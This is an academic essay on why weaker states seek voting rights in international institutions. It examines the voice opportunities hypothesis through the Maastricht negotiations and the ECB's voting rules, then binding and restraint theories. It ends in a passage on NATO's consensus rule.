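In January 1987 investors again sold francs for marks, and the governments had to change the central exchange rates. French ministers blamed German policy. That September the central bank governors, meeting in Basel, and the finance ministers, meeting at Nyborg in Denmark, agreed to let central banks borrow from one another to support a currency before it reached its limit, and gave them an extra month to repay. France had wanted more help of this kind. But a central bank still needed the Bundesbank's consent to use marks for this purpose, and no other country gained a say in German interest rates.

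Early in 1988 the French finance minister, Édouard Balladur, sent his counterparts a memorandum objecting that the weaker currency had to adjust even when the stronger country's policy was too restrictive. His Italian colleague, Giuliano Amato, made a similar complaint. France also sought consultation, the weakest right a partner can have. That January it agreed with Germany on a joint economic and financial council, but the Bundesbank resisted anything that might limit its independence, and the council remained advisory.

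The German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, published his own proposal for a European central bank in February. In June the heads of government asked a committee of mostly central bankers, chaired by Commission president Jacques Delors, to work out the steps towards monetary union. The Delors Report of April 1989 proposed three stages, ending in locked exchange rates and a common monetary policy. A council of national central bank governors and a small central board would make that policy independently of governments. The report left the voting procedures to a later treaty.

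The twelve governments agreed on that treaty at Maastricht in December 1991. Mitterrand and the Italian prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, obtained a deadline of 1 January 1999 for the last stage to begin among the states that qualified. The deadline addressed a commitment problem, since Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported monetary union, but a later German government might have preferred to keep postponing it.

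### One governor, one vote

The treaty came with a statute for the European Central Bank. Under Article 10, the Governing Council consists of the governors of the national central banks and the bank's executive board, which has up to six members. Each council member has one vote on monetary policy. A simple majority decides, and the president breaks ties. Article 7 forbids all council members to take instructions from governments.

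Votes are weighted only on certain financial matters, such as increasing the bank's capital, transferring reserves to it and sharing out its profits. On these matters, each governor's vote counts in proportion to the national central bank's share of the capital, which depends on population and economic output. The board has no votes. A decision usually requires the support of governors whose banks hold two thirds of the capital and make up at least half of the shareholders.

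The difference was very large when the euro began in 1999 with 11 countries:

| Governor from | Share of votes on interest rates | Share of votes on the financial matters |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.9% (1 of 17) | 31.0% |
| France | 5.9% | 21.3% |
| Italy | 5.9% | 18.9% |
| Netherlands | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0.2% |

Germany and the Netherlands could together block decisions on profits and capital. Germany's vote on interest rates counted the same as Luxembourg's, and no member could veto a rate decision.

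A hypothetical case with five central banks shows how much difference a vote could make. Germany wants an interest rate of 8 per cent, the Netherlands 7, France and Belgium 5, and Italy 4. Under the old system, if no one expects devaluations, all five have a rate of 8 per cent. If the five governors vote for what suits their own countries, 5 per cent beats any other rate by a majority.

The statute, however, tells governors to pursue stable prices in the whole currency area. Suppose they do, Germany makes up a third of the area's economy, and the other four want 5 per cent on average. The right rate for the area is then about 8/3 + (2 × 5)/3 = 6 per cent, whoever casts the votes. France is still much better off, because the bank now considers conditions in France as well as in Germany. So part of the weaker partners' gain came from the bank's mandate, and the votes protected them in case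 governors favoured their own countries.

Enlargement led the governments to modify the equal vote. To keep meetings manageable, they capped the governors' votes at 15 and introduced a rotation, which started in January 2015 when Lithuania became the nineteenth member. The governors of the five largest countries, ranked by the size of their economies and financial sectors, share four votes, and the others share 11. The votes rotate monthly among the governors in each group, while the six board members always vote. Governors without a vote still attend and speak.

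In 2015 the 14 governors in the second group each voted 79 per cent of the time. The governors from the five largest countries share four votes, so each of them, including the Bundesbank's president, votes 80 per cent of the time and cannot vote one month in five. Croatia joined the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria in January 2026, so 16 governors now share the second group's 11 votes and each votes 69 per cent of the time. One more member would bring in a third group. The five largest countries would keep their four votes, the next 11 would share eight and the smallest six would share three, so each of those six would vote half the time.

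### The hypothesis and its limits

Grieco set out the voice opportunities hypothesis in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995) and developed it in *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (1996). It holds that when states that already share an interest negotiate the rules of a joint arrangement, the weaker but still influential partners will seek rules that give them effective voice opportunities, to prevent or at least reduce their domination by stronger partners. Their voice is effective if their views reliably affect what the institution does.

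Because the hypothesis concerns partners that are "still influential", it fits France and Italy, whose participation Germany had reason to want, much better than Luxembourg or Portugal. Sadeh and Verdun doubt that small states were crucial to monetary union, since once France and Germany had agreed, the others could join or stay out but could not stop it. They also report the argument that poorer members accepted the union in return for money from the new Cohesion Fund. Some small countries were content to follow Germany. Wim Duisenberg, president of the Dutch central bank, was nicknamed "Mr Fifteen Minutes" because the bank copied the Bundesbank's interest rate changes so promptly.

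The hypothesis also predicts only what weaker partners will seek, not whether they will get it or why a stronger partner would agree. For Maastricht, it predicts that France and Italy would push to replace a system in which Germany decided alone with one in which they had a reliable say. They did, and the sequence from Basel-Nyborg to the treaty supports Grieco, because they kept asking for more after each smaller concession left German interest rates under German control.

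### A puzzle for neorealism

Grieco wanted to solve a problem for neorealism, the theory associated with Kenneth Waltz that explains states' behaviour mainly by the distribution of power among them. Neorealists argue that states guard their independence because there is no authority above them, and worry that a partner's larger gains will one day become a threat. Koukoudakis, in *European Integration and the Re-conceptualization of State Sovereignty*, summarises Waltz as holding that western Europeans could cooperate during the Cold War because the two superpowers had taken over responsibility for their security. In 1990 John Mearsheimer expected mistrust to return once the Cold War ended. A year later, Germany's neighbours agreed to share a currency with it, even though it was newly united and by far the most populous member of the Community.

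Grieco's own earlier work made this harder to explain. In 1988 he had proposed that a state values cooperation according to the formula

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If monetary union is worth 4 to France and 6 to Germany, France values it at 2 when k is 1, and at −2 when k is 3. A neighbour's sudden growth would seem to call for a high k, and so for a refusal. One way to fit the voice hypothesis to this formula is that a say in the institution makes the gap less alarming, because France can then help to prevent Germany from exploiting it.

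Critics said Grieco had added the hypothesis to rescue the theory. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) argued that realists have always treated institutions as reflections of power, whereas Grieco allowed legal voting rights to move power from the strong to the weak. They also thought his version ruled out no outcome, because a state facing a powerful neighbour might balance against it, submit to it or make a contract with it on terms that favoured either side. They made a similar complaint about k, because a refusal always fits a high k and an acceptance a low one unless something independent determines its value.

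Grieco had anticipated part of this by appealing to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who held that scientists may fairly protect a theory's core with extra hypotheses, so long as these lead to new discoveries. He also noted that in 1958 Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, had described the European Coal and Steel Community as a French attempt to limit and channel German power. Realists had therefore used the idea long before Maastricht posed a problem for their theory. Feaver, Hellman and colleagues' *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, a published exchange on the critique, includes Peter Feaver's reply that the critique defined realism too rigidly.

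Whether the hypothesis counts as realist matters little to whether it is true. The charge that it rules nothing out is more serious, but it applies better to Grieco's wider theory than to this claim about negotiations. If France and Italy had accepted a central bank in which votes followed economic size, or had been satisfied with the credit they got in 1987, the hypothesis would have been wrong about the leading case. But Grieco could not predict Germany's behaviour. Legro and Moravcsik observe that, to explain why Germany agreed, he had to suggest that it shared in common gains, or that one side or both had misjudged the costs. He also left open whether the new institutions or German power would matter more in future. That doubt was reasonable at the time. In early 1994, after the currency crises, the economic spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats wanted to delay the whole timetable by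 ten years.

### Economic interests and German unification

Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) offers the best-known alternative to the voice opportunities thesis. Moravcsik argues that governments represented the economic interests of their own producers and voters, bargained hard, and gave up only as much sovereignty as suited them, and that the result especially reflected the interests of the most powerful states. German exporters wanted stable exchange rates now that money moved freely across Europe. France and the Mediterranean countries wanted looser monetary policy than the Bundesbank set, and a committee was likely to provide it.

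For France, Moravcsik's explanation is hard to tell apart from Grieco's. A government would ask for a seat on the committee that sets interest rates whether it disliked high German rates or feared German domination. There is some evidence from the early 1980s, when French and Italian complaints were milder because German policy suited their fight against inflation. If France and Italy had objected to dependence itself, they should have complained just as much then. This favours Moravcsik, although a weaker partner may not mind lacking a say until it disagrees with the stronger partner's decisions.

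Germany's motives are a better test. A popular account, which Grieco partly accepted, is that Kohl gave up the mark to win his neighbours' consent to German unification. Legro and Moravcsik object that Germany's commitment to monetary union began months or even years before unification and did not weaken afterwards. The dates support them, since Genscher made his proposal 21 months before the Berlin Wall fell and the Delors Report appeared seven months before. But in December 1989, a month after the Wall fell, Kohl agreed at Strasbourg to open treaty negotiations by the end of 1990. Unification may therefore have settled the timing of a project that Germany was already considering.

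France probably could not have punished Germany, either. Sadeh and Verdun cite a claim that French officials threatened to block or delay unification by using France's position as one of the four powers that had occupied Germany, but they find it hard to imagine that France could have prevented it. They give more weight to a division within Germany. Since the 1960s the chancellery and the foreign ministry had wanted monetary integration to improve relations with France, and they overcame the Bundesbank's opposition when they could persuade German industry and banks that Germany faced a foreign policy crisis.

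### The single market and domestic politics

Functional explanations start from the single market, which the Community planned to complete by the end of 1992. A country cannot have free movement of money, a fixed exchange rate and an independent monetary policy all at once. Once governments had agreed to free movement, those that wanted stable exchange rates had to give up setting their own interest rates, and a common currency was one way to do so.

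This explains the pressure for change better than the choice of monetary union. In 1990 Britain proposed a "hard ECU", a parallel currency issued by the Community that governments would never devalue against any national one. It would have eased trade while leaving the Bundesbank in charge of German interest rates, but Germany's partners did not adopt it. The economic gains from removing currency exchange also look too small to justify such an upheaval, since Sadeh and Verdun note that the Commission itself put them at 0.4 per cent of the members' combined output. France was also asking for symmetry before the governments adopted the directive on free movement of capital in June 1988.

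Domestic explanations concern who gains and loses within each country. Exporters and banks tend to like fixed exchange rates, while firms that compete with imports may want a government that can devalue. Ministers could also use Europe as an excuse. French Socialists, for example, found unpopular cuts easier to defend as a contribution to integration than as a concession to the Bundesbank. Sadeh and Verdun regard these motives as too opportunistic to explain such a long-term project, though such motives can explain why a government supported it at a particular moment. Shared ideas also made a common bank easier to design. By 1988 most of Europe's central bankers agreed that stable prices should come first and that politicians should not control monetary policy.

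### Who could go ahead without whom

Partners may also agree because they fear being left behind. Schneider and Cederman (1994), in *The change of tide in political cooperation*, modelled European summits as a contest between governments that want a more ambitious treaty and a "laggard" that prefers a modest one. The laggard can threaten to leave, and the others can threaten to go ahead without it. Neither side fully knows what the other could bear, so both may bluff, and talks can fail even though everyone wants some agreement.

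In a simple example where each government knows how the others value each outcome, the ambitious governments value their treaty at 10 with the laggard included, and the modest treaty at 6. If their treaty would still be worth 8 without the laggard, they can credibly threaten to exclude it. If their treaty would be worth only 3 without the laggard, they have to accept the laggard's terms. In 1978 France and Germany could build the European Monetary System without Britain, and they did. At Maastricht Britain could in theory have vetoed monetary union, but it settled for the right to stay out.

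Germany's partners could not threaten to exclude Germany, because a common currency without the mark would not have given them the influence they wanted over the interest rates that Germany set. Germany could therefore insist on its own design even though its partners had started the campaign. The threat of exclusion explains why reluctant governments did not stop the treaty and why it contained so much that Germany wanted, but not why France and Italy wanted a common bank.

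### Vetoes given up in 1986

The twelve members signed the Single European Act in February 1986, replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting for most of the laws needed to create the single market. If weaker states value protection from stronger ones, it seems strange that they gave up vetoes so readily. Denmark and Greece did resist. When the Italian chairman called a vote on opening the treaty negotiations at the Milan summit of June 1985, they and Britain voted against, but the other seven members outvoted them. The Benelux countries supported majority voting, as they had when de Gaulle attacked it twenty years earlier.

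In 1986, a proposal needed 54 of the 76 votes in the Council. West Germany, France, Italy and Britain had ten each and Spain had eight, which makes 48. Adding Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands or Portugal, with five votes each, brought the total to 53, one short. The five largest states therefore needed at least two of the seven smaller ones, which together had about a sixth of the population and 37 per cent of the votes. Under the Treaty of Rome, three large states had been able to outvote all of Benelux on a Commission proposal. A small state gave up its own veto in 1986. In return, it got a share in a blocking minority, and the other members lost the power to keep their markets closed to it.

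Governments kept their vetoes over taxes, the free movement of people and workers' rights. The Act also provided that any new monetary institution would require a treaty amendment ratified by all the members. Germany, which was content with the monetary status quo, could therefore refuse a common central bank indefinitely. The vetoes that the weaker partners gave up were over trade rules, which they wanted to change.

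### A bank on German lines

Germany's partners got a central bank much like the Bundesbank. It was independent of governments, its first duty was to keep prices stable, and it could not lend to finance ministries. States had to bring down their inflation and deficits before they could join the monetary union. France did not get the stronger political counterweight to the bank that it had wanted.

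Even the equal vote may have been less of a concession by Germany than it appears. The heads of the regional central banks sat beside the directors on the Bundesbank's own council, and Bremen's had the same vote as Bavaria's. If governors are independent experts who serve the whole currency area, there is no reason to give the one from the largest country more votes. Germany could accept the rule as part of its own model, and France and Italy because it ended German control. Because both sides had reason to want the rule, its adoption alone does not prove that fear of domination produced it.

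The equal vote is also limited to monetary policy. Governments decide separately on limits to public borrowing and on help for members in trouble, and Schild finds that France and Germany have had unequal influence over reforms in these areas since 1999.

The change in control over interest rates, however, was real. During the crises of 1992 and 1993, the Bundesbank could decide how many marks to spend supporting the lira or the franc, whatever the rules of the European Monetary System required. After 1999 it had no separate currency to withhold. To set interest rates alone again, Germany would have to leave the euro and accept the consequences.

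## Why a stronger partner might keep to the rules: theories from 1998 to 2006

Germany would find it very expensive to leave the euro, but most treaty clauses carry no comparable penalty. A strong state that dislikes the result of a vote can often ignore it. Several theories published between 1998 and 2006 offer reasons why such a state would comply anyway. Some assume that the stronger partner expects to lose power, and others that it expects to gain more.

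### Restraint as an investment

John Ikenberry's theory is about a state at the height of its power. He used it in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) to explain why American alliances outlived the Soviet threat. In *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2001) he extended it to the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

A state that has just won such a war can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will support willingly. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To get their support, the leading state practices strategic restraint, which means joining institutions that limit how it may use its power and giving weaker states access to its decisions.

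Both sides gain something. Weaker states get a more predictable leader and regular channels for arguing with it when they need to rebuild. The leader has to do less to make others obey, and it gets rules that may keep favouring it after its advantage has shrunk. Ikenberry's 2019 preface to the book, which also appears in the Polish edition *Po zwycięstwie*, gives the International Monetary Fund as an example, since the Fund strengthened and prolonged American economic influence.

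Suppose Norland has won a war that ruined Estmark and Velia, and expects to dominate them for ten years. It could dictate terms and take 10 a year from them, but it would spend 4 of that on garrisons and threats. Once they recovered, it would get only 2 a year. Under rules its neighbours accept, it would get 5 a year throughout. Over twenty years, Norland would get 80 by dictating terms and 100 under the rules. But if it values income in any year at 90 per cent of the same income a year earlier, the totals are 43.6 and 43.9, and a slightly less patient government would dictate terms.

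Norland makes its sacrifice in the first ten years, when it could most easily break the rules, so Ikenberry has to explain why a leader would keep to them. Part of his answer is that democracies can make more credible commitments. American politics was open enough for allied governments to see decisions coming and argue against them, so they had voice opportunities in Washington as well as in the formal institutions. He also argues that breaking away gets harder with time, because firms, ministries and voters come to depend on the arrangement and oppose any leader who wants to abandon it.

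He calls this kind of order "constitutional" because it limits what a state can do with a temporary advantage. A party that loses an election can accept the result if the winner cannot use one term in office to stay in power for good. Weaker states can likewise accept some losses if the stronger one cannot turn its gains into permanent control.

Ikenberry expects such orders where the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. In 1815 Britain led, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments involved could not commit themselves. His clearest example of this problem is the eccentric personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia. In 1919 the leading Western powers were democracies, and he thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on missed opportunities and President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness. His explanation may be right,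 but it leaves 1945 as the only strong case for the theory.

Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia. Because the Cold War also gave these states a reason to cooperate, Ikenberry relies on evidence from after it ended. Many realists expected the Western alliances to weaken, and some expected other states to unite against the United States. Instead, the institutions survived and some expanded.

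### Whether institutions bind when it matters

Randall Schweller, a realist, praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions could limit a dominant state's power (Schweller 2001, *The Problem of International Order Revisited*). *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller), a published exchange of letters that continued the argument, quotes the core of his review, that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". In his view, an institution controlled by Washington can bind America's allies but not America, and one independent of Washington has no means of making Washington obey.

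On this view, the allies had no reason to expect the United States to harm them after the Cold War, so they did not turn against it. The institutions lasted because their members were already at peace and had the same goals.

Schweller's dilemma overlooks the possibility that an institution with no power of enforcement may still restrain a member that would lose something valuable by defying it. Whether this happens in practice has to be judged from the record, and critics list many American violations. The American Prospect's *Waning American World* calls it a fiction that institutions largely restrained the United States before George W. Bush took office. The review cites the invasions of Grenada and Panama, the bombing of Iraq and Kosovo without United Nations approval, and the unilateral abandonment of the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system in the early 1970s.

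Some of these cases damage Ikenberry's argument more than others. Glaser (2019) points out that the idea of a liberal international order concerns relations among its members and neglects their relations with outsiders. Grenada and Panama had little part in the bargain that Ikenberry describes, so invading them did not break a promise to France or Japan. Washington's decision to end the exchange-rate system is better evidence for Schweller, because it affected America's main partners on a matter that the postwar rules covered, and Washington did not ask them first.

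In the same exchange, Robert Jervis largely accepted that institutions are too weak to stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. He argued that they matter earlier, by affecting what its leaders want and can do. His example was Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, so the country had less reason to build them, and no later chancellor has had them to use. Jervis admitted that keeping West Germany from building nuclear weapons was essentially an American policy, though he thought it would probably have failed without NATO.

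Schweller replied that such a claim is very hard to disprove, because its defenders can always say that there would have been more violations without the institution. He proposed watching what happens as the leading state declines. If Jervis is right, even then members should depart from the rules less and less often. More frequent departures would suggest that the rules probably depended on the leader's power. This is a fair test in principle, but it would take decades, and scholars would first have to agree on when the decline began.

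Henry Nau, the third correspondent, noticed that Ikenberry's account treats the gap in power and the type of state as the main causes. Institutions appear only where those conditions already hold. If that is right, a weaker partner should care more about whether the stronger one is a democracy than about its own number of votes.

Ikenberry has since softened his claims somewhat. In his 2019 preface, he writes that institutions may not fully bind a dominant state, but that they help to shape and limit its behavior, more in some regions than in others. He accepts that American restraint during the Cold War had more causes than were needed to explain it, and that the Bush administration's foreign policy seemed to contradict the theory. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) also considers the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Ikenberry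 now thinks he originally overstated the order's durability. The milder version of his theory is easier to defend but less useful to a state in Estmark's position, which needs to know whether Norland will obey the rules when it most wants to break them.

### A bargain with a rising power

Trusting in good intentions, as Schweller does, has a weakness too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier observe that a state may sincerely signal peaceful aims and then get a new government, as Germany did between the wars. They propose institutional binding, which means joining a growing power to an institution that it would be worse off leaving or overriding. Ikenberry's leader expects to decline and wants rules that will protect it later, whereas the stronger partner in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier's model is still growing, so the rules will constrain it more as time passes.

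The model has a rising state, H, and a coalition of its neighbours, C. In each period they divide a resource of size 1, such as territory. H claims a share x, and C either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights. War reduces C's payoff once, by c, and the winner takes everything from then on. H's chance of winning is p<sub>1</sub> in the first period and rises to p<sub>2</sub> from the second. Both sides value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

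C can always fight at once, while H is still weak. That would give it an expected 1 − p<sub>1</sub> in every period, minus the cost of the war, which is equivalent to paying c(1 − δ) per period for ever. So C will accept an institution only if it receives at least

1 − p<sub>1</sub> − c(1 − δ)

in each period. Once H has grown, it could leave and demand as much as C would concede to avoid a war. H will therefore stay only if it receives at least

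p<sub>2</sub> + c(1 − δ).

These add up to 1 + p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>, which exceeds the resource they have to divide by p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>, the shift in power.

Suppose p<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, p<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5. C needs 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, and H needs 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. Without an institution, C attacks, because war gives it 0.65 per period, or 6.5 in total. Even if H gave up the whole resource in the first period, C would expect only 0.35 in each later period, when H could demand the rest, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15.

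An institution can prevent this war if it adds 0.30 per period that goes to H and that H would lose by leaving. Membership also has sovereignty costs, because each side gives up some control of its own affairs. If each side's sovereignty cost is 0.05, the institution has to add 0.40, because H must compensate C as well as bear its own cost.

The institution can also work without creating new wealth if leaving carries a penalty. H then receives 0.35 as a member. It could take 0.65 by leaving, but a penalty of 0.30 per period would reduce that to 0.35. H accepts these terms at the start because the alternative is an early war, from which it expects 0.30 minus its own costs of fighting.

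Now suppose that H grows much faster and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.95:

| Per period | p<sub>2</sub> = 0.6 | p<sub>2</sub> = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for C | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Minimum for H | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| What H must lose by leaving | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If the founders expected the smaller shift and built in an exit cost of 0.30, H now gains 0.35 per period by leaving, and C's share falls from 0.65 to zero. C would have the same votes when H left as when they signed the treaty. A frozen voting rule therefore protects the weaker side only while the exit cost is at least as large as the shift in power.

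Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier use the same conditions to explain why nobody tried integration before 1914. Many people then expected a short war with small losses, and nationalism made it politically difficult to give up any sovereignty. The First World War changed both, but France and Germany still did not integrate in the 1920s. French officials had proposed integration plans before the war ended, but Britain and the United States rejected them. The paper leaves open why France did not go ahead anyway.

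### What Germany would have lost by leaving

The difficulty of leaving is the hardest part of the theory to find in the European record. The proposed European army would have made leaving difficult, but the French parliament rejected it. That left the common market to tie the members together. Trade among the six grew by half between 1958 and 1960.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier count a gain as a restraint on Germany only if Germany would lose it by leaving, and they do not believe that the other members would have closed their markets if Germany had left. They give more weight to the Community's budget, which compensated farmers and poorer regions for the effects of competition. Without German money, those groups would have demanded protection from their own governments, and trade would have suffered. But the two writers concede that, judged by the size of this budget, the EU is not an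 impressive binding mechanism.

They also point to investments that are worth much less outside the relationship, such as a factory built to supply customers in a neighbouring country. The euro added another exit cost, since a country that left would have to print and circulate a new currency. Britain's departure suggests the paper underestimated the cost of losing the market itself, because British exporters have faced customs checks and new paperwork at the EU's border since 2021.

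The theory requires the exit cost to keep up with German growth, but the paper does not estimate the two in comparable units. Another explanation is that American troops and NATO restrained Germany. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier accept that these helped, but reply that few people in the early 1950s foresaw how long the American guarantee would last. That uncertainty gave France a good reason to want integration in 1950, but it does not show that integration was what restrained Germany in later decades.

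### Vetoes for large questions, fixed weights for small ones

The institution also needs a voting rule that preserves the original balance of power while H grows. In the example, leaving sovereignty costs aside, C should keep 65 per cent of the influence and H 35 per cent. The simplest method is to agree on a division at the start and let every member veto any change to it.

But a veto on everything would halt ordinary business. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier recommend unanimity for questions whose outcome affects many others, such as admitting new members or rewriting the treaty, and qualified majority voting with fixed weights for the many smaller questions. A member that loses a vote on fishing quotas may win the next one on food labels, so over many votes its results should roughly reflect its weight. A single decision to change the weights could undo this, so that decision needs unanimity.

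The European Communities broadly followed this pattern. Members kept unanimity for enlargement and institutional reform. On questions decided by qualified majority, the largest states kept equal votes, so the gap between Germany's shares of votes and output grew from 9 per cent in 1952 to 16 per cent by 1995. In the 15-member EU, before the 2004 enlargement, Germany had 22 per cent of the population and 11 per cent of the votes.

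These figures are good evidence that the members froze the large states' votes relative to one another. They are weaker evidence that the weights matched the balance of power at the start, as the model requires, because France and Germany both had fewer votes in 1952 than their economies would have justified. Economic output is also an imperfect measure of a state's chance of winning a war. The freeze ended in November 2014, when a rule that counts population replaced the fixed weights under the Treaty of Lisbon, so Germany now counts for more than France.

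The theory does make sense of a long-standing disagreement between France and Germany. Germany has at times pushed for a more federal Europe, while France has wanted national governments to stay in charge. A central government answerable to European voters would give Germany, the most populous country, more influence, whereas national vetoes protect the other countries. This would explain why France did not favour a strong centre, as it should have if the aim were simply to put Germany under European authority.

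### What the binding model takes for granted

The model assumes that both sides know how much stronger H will become. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier say that its predictions would hold if the change were only probable, but this depends largely on how the founders set the exit cost. Suppose that p<sub>2</sub> is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.95, and that the exit cost is 0.30. H stays in the first case and leaves in the second, so C expects 0.65 in the first period and an average of 0.325 afterwards. Joining is then worth about 3.6 to C, compared with 6.5 from fighting at once. To reassure C fully, the exit cost would have to be 0.65, enough to keep H in even after the larger shift. H may also know more than C about its own prospects, and it has good reason to understate them.

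Another assumption is that H and C each act as one player. The coalition's members may disagree or leave the effort to others, which makes resisting H harder. If c rises from 0.5 to 1.5, C's minimum falls to 0.55 and H's rises to 0.75. The total is still 1.30, so binding remains possible, but on worse terms for the weaker side. The paper suggests that France and Britain strengthened Germany's bargaining position in this way by disagreeing about how to contain it. Divisions within H can help the coalition, because exporters who would lose their markets have a reason to oppose leaving.

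The most doubtful assumption is that H cannot reduce its exit cost. A state that expects to want to leave later can prepare by finding other customers, duplicating the supplies it gets from its partners or keeping a separate military command. In the version with a penalty, H receives 0.35 as a member. If it can cut the penalty from 0.30 to 0.10, leaving is worth 0.55, so H benefits from these preparations as long as they cost less than 0.20 per period. H could make them without breaking a rule or losing a vote, so its partners would learn more by watching for such preparations than by watching how it votes.

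The binding model covers only the harm that leaving would do to the stronger partner. But its exit may also hurt the weaker partners, which again raises Bowker's worry that the stronger partner will threaten to leave to win concessions.

### Unanimity without an enforcer

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue that many international organisations decide by unanimity because no authority could make an outvoted state comply. Most theories of voting assume instead that someone will enforce the result, and they usually find that some kind of majority rule is best.

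In their model, members face a series of proposals for joint action, and each action works only if everyone takes part. Before a proposal arrives, no member knows whether it will be for or against. Suppose there are three equal states, and a supporter of each action gains a net 0.5 while an opponent loses 0.7. If two are in favour, the group gains 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. All three would therefore choose majority rule in advance, if they could trust one another to obey it.

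When disobedience would end cooperation for good, the outvoted state will accept its loss of 0.7 only if future cooperation is worth more. If each state is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, all three favour it one time in eight and exactly two favour it three times in eight. Each state therefore expects 1/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.1 from each future proposal. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future proposals are worth 0.9, so the outvoted state complies. With a discount factor of 0.8, they are worth 0.4, so the outvoted state refuses and majority rule fails.

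Unanimity would give each member less, 0.0625 per proposal, but no member would ever have to act against its own interests. The members would therefore only need to coordinate, without any enforcement.

The same reasoning supports different voting rules for different questions. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a rare proposal has stakes three times as high as usual, an outvoted state would have to accept a loss of 2.1 to preserve cooperation worth 0.9, and it would refuse. The members therefore do best with majority voting for ordinary business and unanimity for exceptional cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier make much the same recommendation, although they reach it by asking how to preserve a balance of power.

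The fuller 2003 working paper, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, adds some predictions. Majority rule should be more common in organisations that make decisions often and whose member governments are stable and usually agree. Payments to the losing side make majority rule easier to sustain, but they are not enough if members care too little about the future. As an organisation grows, it may change from unanimity to majority rule, as the International Standards Organization did in the 1970s, but it should never change back.

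The European Communities did change back in practice after the Luxembourg compromise of 1966, which counts against the prediction, although the treaty stayed the same. But the reason for the change fits the model well, since nobody could force France to accept being outvoted.

Maggi and Morelli assume that all members are alike before a proposal arrives, which limits how well their model applies to unequal partners. A strong state usually has better alternatives to cooperation. If one of the three states could earn 0.05 per period by itself, it would lose 0.45 rather than 0.9 if cooperation ended, and it would no longer accept a loss of 0.7. The strong state, which the others most want to restrain, would then be the member most likely to disobey a majority.

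Unanimity avoids this difficulty only where the stronger partner cannot act alone. One of their examples is a common tariff, which a single member can undermine by refusing to apply it. If Norland charges 25 per cent on foreign steel while Estmark still charges 5, importers will land their steel in Estmark and drive it across the border. Norland could stop them only by bringing back customs checks, which would end the customs union. Estmark's veto over the tariff is therefore fairly secure. A veto over subsidies would be less secure, because Norland can subsidise its own mills without Estmark's help.

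## NATO's consensus rule from 1949 to 2026

Twelve states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization in 1949, and it now has 32 members. Each member can block a joint decision, so Iceland, which has no army, has the same veto as the United States, which usually spends more on defence than all the others combined. But the United States can also do by itself much of what the alliance does jointly, just as Norland can subsidise its steel mills even if Estmark objects. NATO's history therefore helps show how useful a veto is against a partner that may not need anyone's consent.

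### Deciding without a vote

The North Atlantic Treaty contains little about how members should make decisions. Article 9 sets up a Council on which every member has a seat and requires it to be able to meet promptly. Article 10 allows members to invite another European state to join only "by unanimous agreement". For most other matters, members developed the practice of consensus, in which they decide without a vote once no member objects. The treaty never mentions this rule, although the alliance's daily work depends on it, according to a memo from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024).

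According to NATO, member governments consult one another until they reach a decision they can all accept. They have done this in the Council and in every committee since 1949. They never vote, so they need no voting weights. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, each of the 32 members has 3.1 per cent, so the United States has the same share as Montenegro.

Consensus requires slightly less of a government than a unanimous vote would, because the government doesn't have to declare its support. The Congressional Research Service (2003) gives the example of Greece in 1999, when NATO was preparing to bomb Serbia over Kosovo. The Greek government was very uncomfortable with the war, but it knew its allies wanted to act and chose not to object.

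NATO's silence procedure makes consensus easier to reach. The Secretary General or a committee's chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and it is approved unless a member objects in writing by then. A government can therefore let a measure through without defending it in public. If a government "breaks silence", the draft normally goes back for more discussion. NATO does not usually reveal who objected, though the name often leaks. The procedure also puts the burden on the objector, and a small state that depends on its allies for protection may hesitate to hold up the others.

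### Whether the smaller founders asked for it

There is little evidence that smaller founders demanded the consensus rule. In 1949 western Europeans had more reason to fear that the United States would leave them to face the Soviet Union alone than that it would dominate them. According to the encyclopedia entry *North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, Washington agreed to protect western Europe only after much prodding by Britain and other European governments.

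Some proposals from the drafting talks concerned relations among the members. In 1948 France suggested an article that would send disputes to the International Court and give the council some powers of conciliation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948, Western Europe, Volume III*. The Office of the Historian also records that when the signatories met in 1949, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, wanted to leave the council's organisation to a working group that included all of them. A small state could expect a hearing in such a group, but this does not show that any small state would have refused to join without a veto.

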